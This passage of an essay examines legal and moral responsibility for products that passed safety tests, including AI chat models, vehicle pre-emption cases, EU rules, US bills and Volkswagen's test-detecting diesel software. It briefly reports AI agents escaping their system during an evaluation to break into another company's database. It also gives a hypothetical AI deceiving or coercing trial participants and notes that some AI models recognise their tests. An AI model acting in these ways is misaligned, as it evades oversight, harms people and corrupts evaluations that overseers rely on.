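*American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Milburn* makes the two approaches look more similar than this suggests. In the majority opinion, Lehrmann gave examples of evidence that might overcome the presumption. A claimant could show that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had never considered misuse of detachable belts, that it had considered only cost, or that new technology or injury data had made the standard inadequate by the time Honda built the car. Geistfeld's exceptions overlap with many of these examples.

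NHTSA had compared the risk of misuse with the cost of other belts and the loss of cargo space. It also banned push-button releases on the detachable anchor to make accidental release less likely. So Honda might have won under Geistfeld's approach too, although it would have had to prove that the agency's analysis was complete and still current. Devine, dissenting in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Milburn*, rejected this focus on the agency's reasoning. The statutory test is whether the standard protected the public adequately, and Devine thought the legislature had left that question to jurors.

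The Texas presumption does not cover manufacturing flaws, according to FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code*. Lehrmann listed ten other states with similar presumptions, some much easier to overcome. In Kansas, a claimant can overcome the presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken further precautions, which is close to what an ordinary negligence claim requires. In Utah, the claimant must offer the same proof that would show the product to be unreasonably dangerous. According to Devine, Utah's highest court thought the presumption still helped manufacturers by impressing on jurors that compliance matters.

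### When federal law displaces the claim

Pre-emption can make a pass decisive in states that would otherwise let a jury weigh it. Congress may expressly displace state claims, or a court may find that a claim would obstruct the purpose of a federal rule. In two pairs of US Supreme Court cases, every maker had met the federal requirements, but only one maker in each pair was protected.

In 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord with no airbag into a tree and was seriously hurt. According to FindLaw's text of *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal crash-protection standard, Standard 208, let manufacturers choose among several "passive restraints", devices such as airbags and automatic belts that work without any action by the passenger. At first, only 10% of a manufacturer's new cars needed one.

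The regulators wanted this variety. Drivers had hated an earlier device that kept the engine from starting until they buckled up, and the regulators feared the same reaction if they required airbags in every car. They also wanted to compare the different devices and give manufacturers time to solve airbags' safety problems. A state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan, so the Court barred Geier's claim by five votes to four.

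The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) concerned a later version of Standard 208. Thanh Williamson was wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan when another vehicle hit it head-on in 2002. She died, while two family members with lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The standard allowed either type of belt in her seat. The regulators were not seeking a mix of belt types and believed the shoulder belt was safer, but they had not required it there because they thought it would not be cost-effective. The Court allowed the family's claim to proceed. It reasoned that many safety rules involve a judgment about cost, and that if every such rule displaced state law, regulators could hardly set a standard that was only a minimum.

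Honda's pass was decisive because the regulators' plan depended on manufacturers being free to choose, while Mazda's was not because the regulators had simply declined to require more. The federal government's lawyers supported the result in both cases, and the Court gave weight to their view. The difference between the two cases helps explain the Texas seat belt case, which involved an even later version of Standard 208. NHTSA's judgment about cost and misuse defeated Sarah Milburn's claim because a Texas statute gave it that effect. Devine, citing *Williamson*, thought federal law alone would not have defeated the claim.

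In *Geier*, the Court also addressed the complaint that juries are inconsistent. Because Congress had kept car makers liable under common law even when they met federal standards, the Court inferred that legislators considered some inconsistency a minor drawback of letting juries enforce safety standards and compensate victims.

For medical devices, the Court looked at how thoroughly the FDA had examined the product. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed about three years after she received it, according to PastPaperHero's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, a student case summary. The pacemaker had reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA checks whether a new device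 is substantially equivalent to one that is exempt from full approval. The Court let Lohr's claims proceed. The FDA had compared her pacemaker with an older device without formally deciding that either was safe.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a balloon catheter that ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. Riegel's doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the labelled limit of eight, and the label advised against using it in arteries like his, but the Court did not base its decision on this misuse. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews the studies, design, manufacturing and labelling of the individual device and weighs its benefits against its risks. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. After approval, a maker cannot change anything that affects safety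 without the FDA's permission. A jury verdict requiring a different design would have added to a federal decision about that specific catheter, so the Court barred the Riegels' claims.

Few products go through such a review. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the 510(k) process and gave premarket approval to 32. Both groups had passed, and a patient would probably not know which review a device had passed. The protection in *Riegel* is also broader than Geistfeld's, because new evidence of danger does not by itself revive a claim. Instead, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and new studies, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

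The warfarin developer could not rely on this reasoning, because no agency examined its model and no statute displaces the family's claims. An auditor who only confirmed that a new version resembled the last one would be doing something close to a 510(k) review. Even a thorough review would cover a later version only if someone controlled changes to the model, as the FDA does for catheters.

### The European Union's new rules

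European law also treats a pass mainly as evidence. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which each member state must write into its own law, applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability and counts software as a product, so it can cover a chat model. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after release and any relevant safety requirements. A developer can therefore cite its compliance, but the court must weigh it alongside the other circumstances.

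As in the United States, breaching a safety rule carries more legal weight than complying with it. If a claimant proves that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker can rebut this presumption, whereas under section 4 of the Restatement the breach itself makes the product defective.

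The directive contains a narrow compliance defence, under which a maker escapes liability only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. The warfarin developer could use this defence if a regulation had ordered chat models to accept whatever tablet strength a user typed, but not if it had only required a test of single questions and left the rest of the design to the developer. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held, in a case about Volkswagen's diesels, that official type approval alone does not excuse a manufacturer.

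A separate defence, which member states may remove, covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. It depends on what was knowable, so a developer cannot establish it just by showing that its own evaluation found nothing. A few long test conversations would probably have revealed the warfarin fault.

The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented a plausible claim. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. An evaluation report that the developer commissioned to defend itself may therefore help the family's case.

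The EU's AI Act contains a "presumption of conformity", which makes it easier to put a high-risk AI system on the market lawfully but is not a defence to a claim for damages. If the provider follows a European harmonised standard, regulators presume that the system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The Act leaves existing rights to compensation in place, and national authorities can demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

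The presumption could still help a developer indirectly. A claimant who cannot prove a breach of the AI Act cannot rely on one to have a court presume a defect under the liability directive. The claimant would then have to show by other means that the product was unsafe, and the court would weigh the developer's conformity among the other circumstances.

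## The case for holding developers liable whatever they passed

In Europe, as in most of the United States, people hurt by a product that passed its tests have to show what was wrong with it or with its maker's conduct. Some lawyers and campaigners think AI companies should have to pay without that proof, because outsiders can rarely get it. The warfarin family can read the dead man's conversation with the model, but they cannot see how the developer trained it, which tests its staff proposed and dropped, or how many other users got the same advice to double their tablets.

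The developer can find all of this out and can reduce risks that no evaluation covered. Its engineers could search conversations for dosing errors, or stop the model from answering dosing questions until they understand why it keeps using wrong numbers. If the developer has to pay for every death its model causes, it has a reason to do these things whether or not a test requires them. Meeting official requirements can hide danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 let critical safety problems persist despite formal compliance.

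Supporters also argue from fairness. The developer earns money from many users and can add the cost of rare accidents to its prices. Without compensation, the family harmed bears the whole loss. On this view, the developer owes compensation even if it tested as well as anyone could have.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that having to prove negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden" for victims. That overstates the difficulty in the United States, where claimants can usually obtain a company's internal records once a lawsuit begins. But a victim's lawyer has to decide whether to take the case before seeing those records, and then pay experts to interpret them.

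### Liability without a defect

American courts have long applied this kind of rule to explosives. If a construction firm's blasting cracks a neighbour's foundations, the firm pays for the repairs even if its crew took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call blasting an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the doctrine, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

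Strict liability for dangerous activities such as blasting goes further than strict product liability, because the claimant does not have to prove a defect. Someone whose house is damaged by blasting only has to prove that the blast caused the damage, whether or not the explosives were certified.

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised the Illinois bill, has proposed applying the doctrine to AI. In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced systems as abnormally dangerous when developers cannot reliably predict or control the systems' abilities.

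A court might disagree on either condition. In 1990, a federal appeals court considered a case in which a tank car had leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. It refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. An AI developer could similarly cite a passed evaluation to argue that thorough testing makes its model safe enough for ordinary negligence rules. A pass could therefore influence whether a court applied strict liability, but it would not be a defence once the court did.

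In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence law is adequate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. But careful drivers also kill people, and negligence law governs most driving. The case for treating AI differently depends on how much danger remains after developers have taken care, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The second condition, that the activity is not in common use, is no easier to apply, because many people use chat models but only a few companies train the most advanced ones.

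The warfarin death fits the doctrine badly, because more careful testing would probably have prevented it. Weil's argument is stronger for systems that act in ways their developers could not have prevented with reasonable care.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two bills for state legislatures. The one on catastrophic harm, published in July 2026, would declare the development of the most advanced AI ultra-hazardous whenever it causes a catastrophe, so courts would not have to decide whether the existing doctrine on ultra-hazardous activities applies. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.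 Illinois's SB 3444 used a similar threshold to decide when a developer would be protected from liability.

Under this bill, a pass would not defeat a claim, because the developer would be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A pass might still help a company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. That company would be liable for five years, but only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable. If a serious evaluation had tested for the relevant capability without finding it, the company could argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

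One death from warfarin is far below the threshold. But the bill adds up harm over any 12-month period as well as within a single event, so if the same fault killed 100 users in a year, their families might have a claim under it.

The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such threshold. It would define advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but the family would still have to prove a defect. To decide whether they had, the court would have to consider whether testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". That includes testing for risky uses the developer could foresee and testing again after major changes. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim.

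This bill therefore treats a pass as evidence, as the American rule does for most products, but it also directs the court to consider the quality of the tests. In Pennsylvania, it would partly reverse the effect of the scaffold decision.

Developers would also have to keep their evaluation results, and records of any decision to release a model despite known risks, for at least six years. A court could draw an inference against a developer that could not produce the relevant records, so developers could not rely on a certificate while withholding the tests behind it.

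### The Senate draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act in March 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. It would cover harms ranging from physical injury to financial loss and psychological anguish. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", claimants would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The warfarin family might then not need to show that anyone could have built a model that rechecks tablet strengths.

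The draft would also require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal evaluations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refuse. Barnes & Thornburg's account mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass. The evaluation results would presumably be evidence about the model's design.

A developer that advertises a passed evaluation could expose itself to another claim. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier product liability bill in the U.S. Congress, would count any material, positive statement about a product as an express warranty. If the warfarin developer had used its auditor's report to advertise the model as reliable for managing tablets, the family could argue that the advertisement was a warranty and that the developer had broken it.

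### Bessent and the liability exemption

On 15 September 2026, Representative Juan Vargas asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a congressional hearing what the administration was doing about AI safety. As Bracken (2026) reported in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Bessent answered that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators of AI "liable for what they build and generate".

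The companies probably were not asking for this. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, quotes its request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and the waiver would have let them discuss safety standards with less fear of breaking it. It would not have stopped the warfarin family from suing. OpenAI had supported a liability shield in Illinois but dropped that support in May. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not think even the antitrust waiver was currently necessary.

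Bessent repeated the accusation in a television interview the following week. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in July. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and to pass it they escaped from OpenAI's system and broke into a database belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that protected developers only after a pass would not have covered this, because the harm happened during the evaluation.

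Bessent can oppose an exemption without supporting strict liability. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Existing law usually requires proof of fault or a defect. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody liable.

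Two proposals in Congress would narrow this gap. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so passing a safety evaluation could help a developer show that its limits were reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so a pass would lose most of its value as a defence.

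### Caution, bankruptcy and misuse

Strict liability could make developers too cautious. A developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit, since a patient who avoids a dangerous dose does not pay the developer what that is worth. The developer might then block every question about medication, and some patients would make worse mistakes on their own. Supporters can reply that developers could raise prices or buy insurance, and would no longer have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. Raising prices would not help much with a free chat model, however. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill reduces the problem by leaving everyday harms under the existing rules, but the warfarin family would then still carry the burden of proof that strict liability was meant to remove.

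No company could pay for a catastrophe. A developer worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $10 billion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one. Weil proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some become ill. The court would order the developer to compensate them and to pay an additional sum for the much greater harm such a system might have caused.

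This would require a change in the law, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Compulsory insurance is another option, but insurers cannot cover unlimited losses either. Kierans and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' liability for accidents to the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can be paid quickly, but the cap does not reduce the damage an accident can do. Kierans and colleagues nevertheless think a cap could encourage AI companies to adopt demanding safety standards, which is close to the bargain that supporters of legal protection propose.

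If a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. But an AI developer has more control over misuse than the telephone companies in Ball's comparison, because it trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how people use it. According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. That precedent supports liability for a careless developer, but less so for one whose security was good.

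The institute's product liability bill excuses a developer who proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. In any of these cases, a claimant would still need to show that the model contributed to the attack. An evaluation comparing what people can do with and without the model could therefore help either side, even where reasonable care is no defence.

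Finally, developers would still have a reason to test if a pass earned them nothing in court, though they might test less. Finding a fault before release is usually cheaper than paying for the deaths it causes. Strict liability could also make it less risky to keep honest records, because a claimant who does not have to prove carelessness gains less from an engineer's memo about a dropped test, except when seeking punitive damages. But claimants do have to prove causation, which is harder when a developer keeps few logs of what its model did. The institute's product liability bill addresses this by letting courts hold missing records against the developer, but its summary of the catastrophe bill mentions no such rule.

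## Can a test take over moral responsibility?

Strict liability does not settle whether a developer's staff did anything morally wrong. A passed safety evaluation may matter more or less to that question than it does in court. Psychologists can measure whether people blame a developer less after a pass, but those measurements don't show whether people should blame it less.

On one view, passing a test does not change who is morally responsible for a product, because people still decide whether to release it. In the warfarin case, managers read the evaluation report and then decided to offer the model to the public. They could have delayed it, released it to fewer people or stopped it from answering questions about doses. The report gave them a reason to go ahead, but they still chose to put other people at risk.

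The managers might reply that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), rejects this excuse. If it excused one company, it would excuse each of its rivals too, and nobody would be responsible for the release. Thompson is also wary of officials who say they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose their options, but they are still responsible for the one they took.

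All this makes the managers answerable for the release, but not yet blameworthy for the death. A surgeon who recommends a sound operation is answerable for recommending it, but nobody should blame the surgeon just because this patient was one of the few who die. The managers could say that they too took a reasonable risk, given the evaluation's results.

### Reliance and innocent ignorance

Nobody can check everything personally. Pilots rely on mechanics, and a manager at an AI company may be unable to judge a medical test but have good reason to trust the doctors who can. If those doctors miss something, the manager's ignorance may be nobody's fault.

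In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), the philosopher Gideon Rosen describes Ed, who watches for signs as he walks through the woods but strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office. In one version, he has a map in his backpack but no reason to think it is there. Rosen considers Ed blameless because morality requires ordinary prudence, not every possible precaution. Blame depends on what Ed had a duty to know, which is much less than he could have found out.

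A developer could likewise say there is always one more test to run. But Rosen adds that an expert whom others trust with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for missing something extremely hard to discover. A company that invites the public to ask about medicines is closer to that expert than to Ed.

Rosen and the philosopher Michael Zimmerman have built a much more sweeping argument on the same excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out its steps. In the warfarin case, suppose a manager approved the release without knowing that the model would keep using a wrong number. The manager is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance is itself the manager's fault. People cannot simply decide what to believe, so the fault must lie in something the manager did earlier, such as cutting long conversations from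 the evaluation. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act". But the manager is to blame for the cut only if the manager knew at the time that it was wrong. If the manager sincerely thought that single questions were enough, that was ignorance too, and any blame for it must rest on a still earlier act. This continues until we reach something the manager did while fully aware that it was wrong. Such acts may be rare, and Rosen doubts that anyone can identify them with confidence.

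If this argument is right, nearly everyone who releases a product in good faith after it passes a safety evaluation is blameless. So is a manager who tests nothing, if they sincerely believe testing is unnecessary and have never knowingly avoided finding out. The pass would hardly matter, since sincerity would be enough to excuse people with or without it. Most philosophers think the argument must go wrong somewhere, though they disagree about where.

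William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), replies with the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are fair. FitzPatrick holds that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to because of vices such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. This applies even if they did not know they were doing wrong. Potter would never rely on a single group of financial analysts with a vested interest, so he should have seen the danger of taking his moral opinions from a similar group. Similarly, a manager who would not buy a company based on the seller's own figures could be expected to ask who chose the questions in a safety evaluation.

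The philosopher Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect people to correct a fault they cannot recognise as one. This objection applies less strongly to a company than to Potter, because a company can employ people to look for what its managers overlook.

Another critic, Alexander Guerrero, argues that a person who realises an act may well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if they are not to blame for being uncertain. AI evaluations often leave developers in this position. The warfarin developer's staff did not know how their model would behave in a long conversation, but they knew, or could easily have seen, that they had not tested one.

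George Sher would blame people for some mistakes that involve neither a known risk nor a vice. In Sher's example, a mother picking up her children from school leaves the family dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, but she gets caught up in a dispute and forgets the dog for hours. Sher thinks she is to blame because she should have remembered and was able to. A conscientious team that never considered that someone might mistype a tablet strength might be to blame for the same reason. But Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people who share Sher's intuition are inferring a lack of concern from the bad outcome. Supporters of legal protection make a similar complaint about jurors.

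Even if the manager's ignorance was culpable, it may reduce the blame for the death. Smith (1983) distinguishes three traditional positions, on which culpable ignorance is no excuse, a partial excuse or a full one. If it is a full excuse, the manager is to blame for cutting the tests but not for the death.

### Four conditions for a pass to excuse

If Rosen's critics are right, good faith alone does not excuse a developer, but reasonable reliance on a passed test still can. That reliance is reasonable only if the test covered the hazard and the developer knew of nothing that contradicted the result, did not shape the test so that the product would pass, and kept monitoring the product after release.

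A pass is evidence only about what the testers examined. If the man had died after one wrong answer to one clear question, the developer could have pointed to its model's good results on similar questions. Those results reveal little about long conversations, so the pass does not excuse the developer here. The developer might have another excuse if nobody could reasonably have thought of the hazard. But Thompson argues that executives can be responsible without having foreseen the exact failure, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The developer could have anticipated such mistakes, because people mistype numbers and long conversations are a normal way to use a chat model.

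The excuse requires having no contrary knowledge because people who know about a danger cannot plead ignorance of it. Nothing in the invented case suggests that anyone at the developer knew. But if an engineer had warned a manager about long conversations, that manager could no longer rely on the pass. Someone who avoided finding out could not rely on it either. FitzPatrick takes from Thomas Aquinas the idea of "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know in order to have an excuse. A company lawyer who advised against testing long conversations because a claimant might later obtain the results would be recommending affected ignorance.

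A developer that designed a test so that its product would pass has arranged the evidence in its own favour. But nearly every AI developer helps design its own tests, so the condition cannot forbid all involvement. Shubhendra Pal Singhal, in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), complains that developers choose the categories of risk, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards sufficient. This is a reason to examine a pass closely, but it does not prove that anyone rigged it. The moral judgment depends on whether the staff chose questions to find faults or to avoid them. The warfarin developer may have used single questions because doctors can mark them quickly, which is an ordinary reason, if not a very good one. If a manager had removed long conversations because early trials went badly, the pass would make the developer look worse. The auditor's approval would not help, because the auditor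 only checked the results against the developer's own criteria.

Developers have a duty to keep watching a model because a test justifies confidence only at one point in time. Each day the developer keeps the model available, its managers in effect decide again that it is safe enough. They could hardly have spotted this man's conversation in the two weeks or so after the bad advice began. But the model had been in use for five months, and if other users had met the same fault, their complaints or an automated search for dosing errors might have revealed it. Such a search would intrude on users' privacy, which might be a reason to limit it. If nobody looked for problems at all, the excuse grew weaker each month.

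The developer clearly fails the coverage condition. Whether it meets the other three depends on facts that would probably not appear in the evaluation report, such as who warned whom and why a test was dropped.

### Many hands

A company's staff know and control different things. One engineer wrote the medical questions, a manager allowed six weeks for the evaluation, an auditor checked the results and an executive approved the release. The executive may have known nothing about the missing tests, and the engineer may have had no say in the schedule. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible.

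Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, they are responsible for different features of the outcome. The warfarin death looks more like the fragmented kind, with the engineer responsible for the narrow questions and the manager for the short schedule.

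In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of four barriers to accountability in computing: the division of work among many people (the problem of "many hands"), the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. A safety evaluation can make the problem of many hands worse because it involves more people and gives all of them a document to cite.

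Thompson objects to holding only the company responsible, because its members are then all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson would examine individuals first, asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. These questions are easier to answer when the outcome is described narrowly. It may be unclear who caused the death, but someone probably decided to leave long conversations out of the evaluation.

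Official inquiries often avoid such questions. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said a list of names would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this made its report a poorer guide for later officials. Singhal similarly wants reports of AI incidents to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

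Thompson accepts that individual shares of blame may add up to less than the harm. To address this, Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to find and correct flaws in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows who is answerable if the flaws remain. These overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, which can conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually work in it. At an AI developer, they could check what each evaluation leaves out.

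### Machines that nobody can predict

There may also be harms for which no human is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but that this would be wrong for a machine that learns if neither can in principle predict its behaviour. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

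The warfarin developer could not have predicted the exact message that told the man to take two tablets, but its staff did not need to do so to discover that their model tends to keep using wrong numbers. They also chose to release the system knowing that nobody could fully predict its answers. Matthias's gap therefore covers only the kinds of harm that reasonable testing and monitoring would have missed, and even then someone may be to blame for releasing a system with so much left unknown.

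A developer that relies on a passed evaluation will also find it awkward to claim that the model's behaviour was unpredictable, because it published the pass as a reason to trust that behaviour. It can consistently say that the behaviour was predictable only in some situations, but then it admits that the pass did not cover the others.

### Blaming the evaluators

Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

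Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but designers had built the misleading control room, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that clogged and started the accident. Similarly, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver monitoring the car faced possible manslaughter charges.

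In the warfarin case, the person closest to the failure is the man who typed the wrong number and died. Blaming him would be a clear case of what Elish describes, since people who manage their own tablets make such slips and he could not see how the model would handle one. Singhal describes the reverse, in which people blame the model instead of its makers. If the developer announced that "the model made an error", the statement would be accurate but would leave out everyone who had decided what to test.

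Evaluators could also easily become a crumple zone. They sign a report that claimants and journalists can read, but the developer may control their access, their deadline and the questions they ask, and it decides whether to release the model. Blaming the warfarin auditor for the missing conversations would mean blaming someone who had no power to add them. People also notice evaluators' successes less than their failures. An article on AIhub argues that people in this position prevent most failures by continually correcting problems, and that the AI system gets the credit.

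Evaluators can deserve blame too. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, notes that when a government official's decision turns out badly, people commonly blame the official and not the adviser, unless the adviser deceived the official or did some other hidden wrong. Thompson rejects automatically excusing advisers on the grounds that they did not cause or intend the outcome, or were only doing their job. The same reasoning can apply to evaluators. The warfarin auditor would share the blame if they had noticed that there were no long conversations and kept quiet, or had certified the model as safe for managing tablets.

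### Sharing blame and shifting it

A developer can share blame with an auditor without being any less to blame. Jurors like those in the Honda case divide responsibility into percentages to set compensation, but moral blame has no fixed total to divide. Olle Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that someone can be fully, though not solely, blameworthy for what another person freely does if they intentionally created the conditions that caused it. Suppose a manager picks a lenient auditor and promises it more work so that it will approve a weak evaluation. The auditor is to blame for approving it, and the manager is fully to blame as well.

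Blomberg's argument is about intentional acts, so it does not settle cases where a developer and an auditor are both careless. Still, it would be odd if the auditor's carelessness made the developer's less serious.

Blame shifts when the developer reasonably relied on the test. Suppose the developer had paid for a thorough test of long conversations, and the auditor had skipped it and invented good results. If the developer had no reason to suspect this and kept watching after release, the blame for the death would fall mainly on the auditor. The developer's managers would be like a driver in Rosen's notes who takes every care and still injures a pedestrian. Rosen thinks such a driver should not feel guilty but may rightly feel miserable, and uses Bernard Williams's term "agent regret" for that misery.

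## Do emissions and crash tests show how a vehicle behaves in use?

People can reasonably rely on a passed test only if products that do well in it also do well in use. Cars provide the longest record for checking this, because governments have tested them for decades and researchers can compare the results with emissions on the road and deaths in real crashes. Europe's laboratory test for diesel emissions poorly predicted what cars emitted in traffic, even when their makers had not cheated. Crash ratings have a better record, at least for the seats and types of collision tested.

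### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm people's health, when nitrogen and oxygen react in the heat of the cylinders. Manufacturers can reduce NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the temperature and the amount of oxygen. But this also makes the engine less efficient and creates soot that can clog its parts. The car's computer continually adjusts how much exhaust goes back into the engine.

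European authorities measured NOx from diesels of the early 2010s with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), a judgment on claims by 1.6 million diesel owners, describes how the car stands on rollers in a room at 20–30°C while a driver follows a speed line on a monitor. The line has four identical city stretches of 195 seconds each, with a top speed of 50 km/h, and then 400 seconds of faster driving that briefly reaches 120 km/h. The test covers 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes. To pass, a car had to average no more than 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard, or 80 under the later Euro 6.

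Software can recognise a test this regular, as some AI models now recognise theirs. On Volkswagen's EA189 diesel engine, it worked roughly like this:

1. When the driver set off, the car could run in a test mode that recirculated a lot of exhaust and produced little NOx.
2. The software compared the car's movements with the pattern of the laboratory test.
3. As long as the two matched, the car stayed in test mode.
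4. Once the driver departed from the pattern, usually within seconds on a real road, the software switched to other settings, which recirculated less exhaust and produced much more NOx.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen a notice of violation that listed the signals the software in its American cars used to detect an emissions test. One was the position of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn while the car is being tested on rollers.

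Cockerill traced the discovery to Daniel Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University. They had tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, and published the results in 2014. They attached portable measuring equipment to the exhaust pipes of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the cars on five set routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle. On the five routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the American limit allowed, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both met the limit on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

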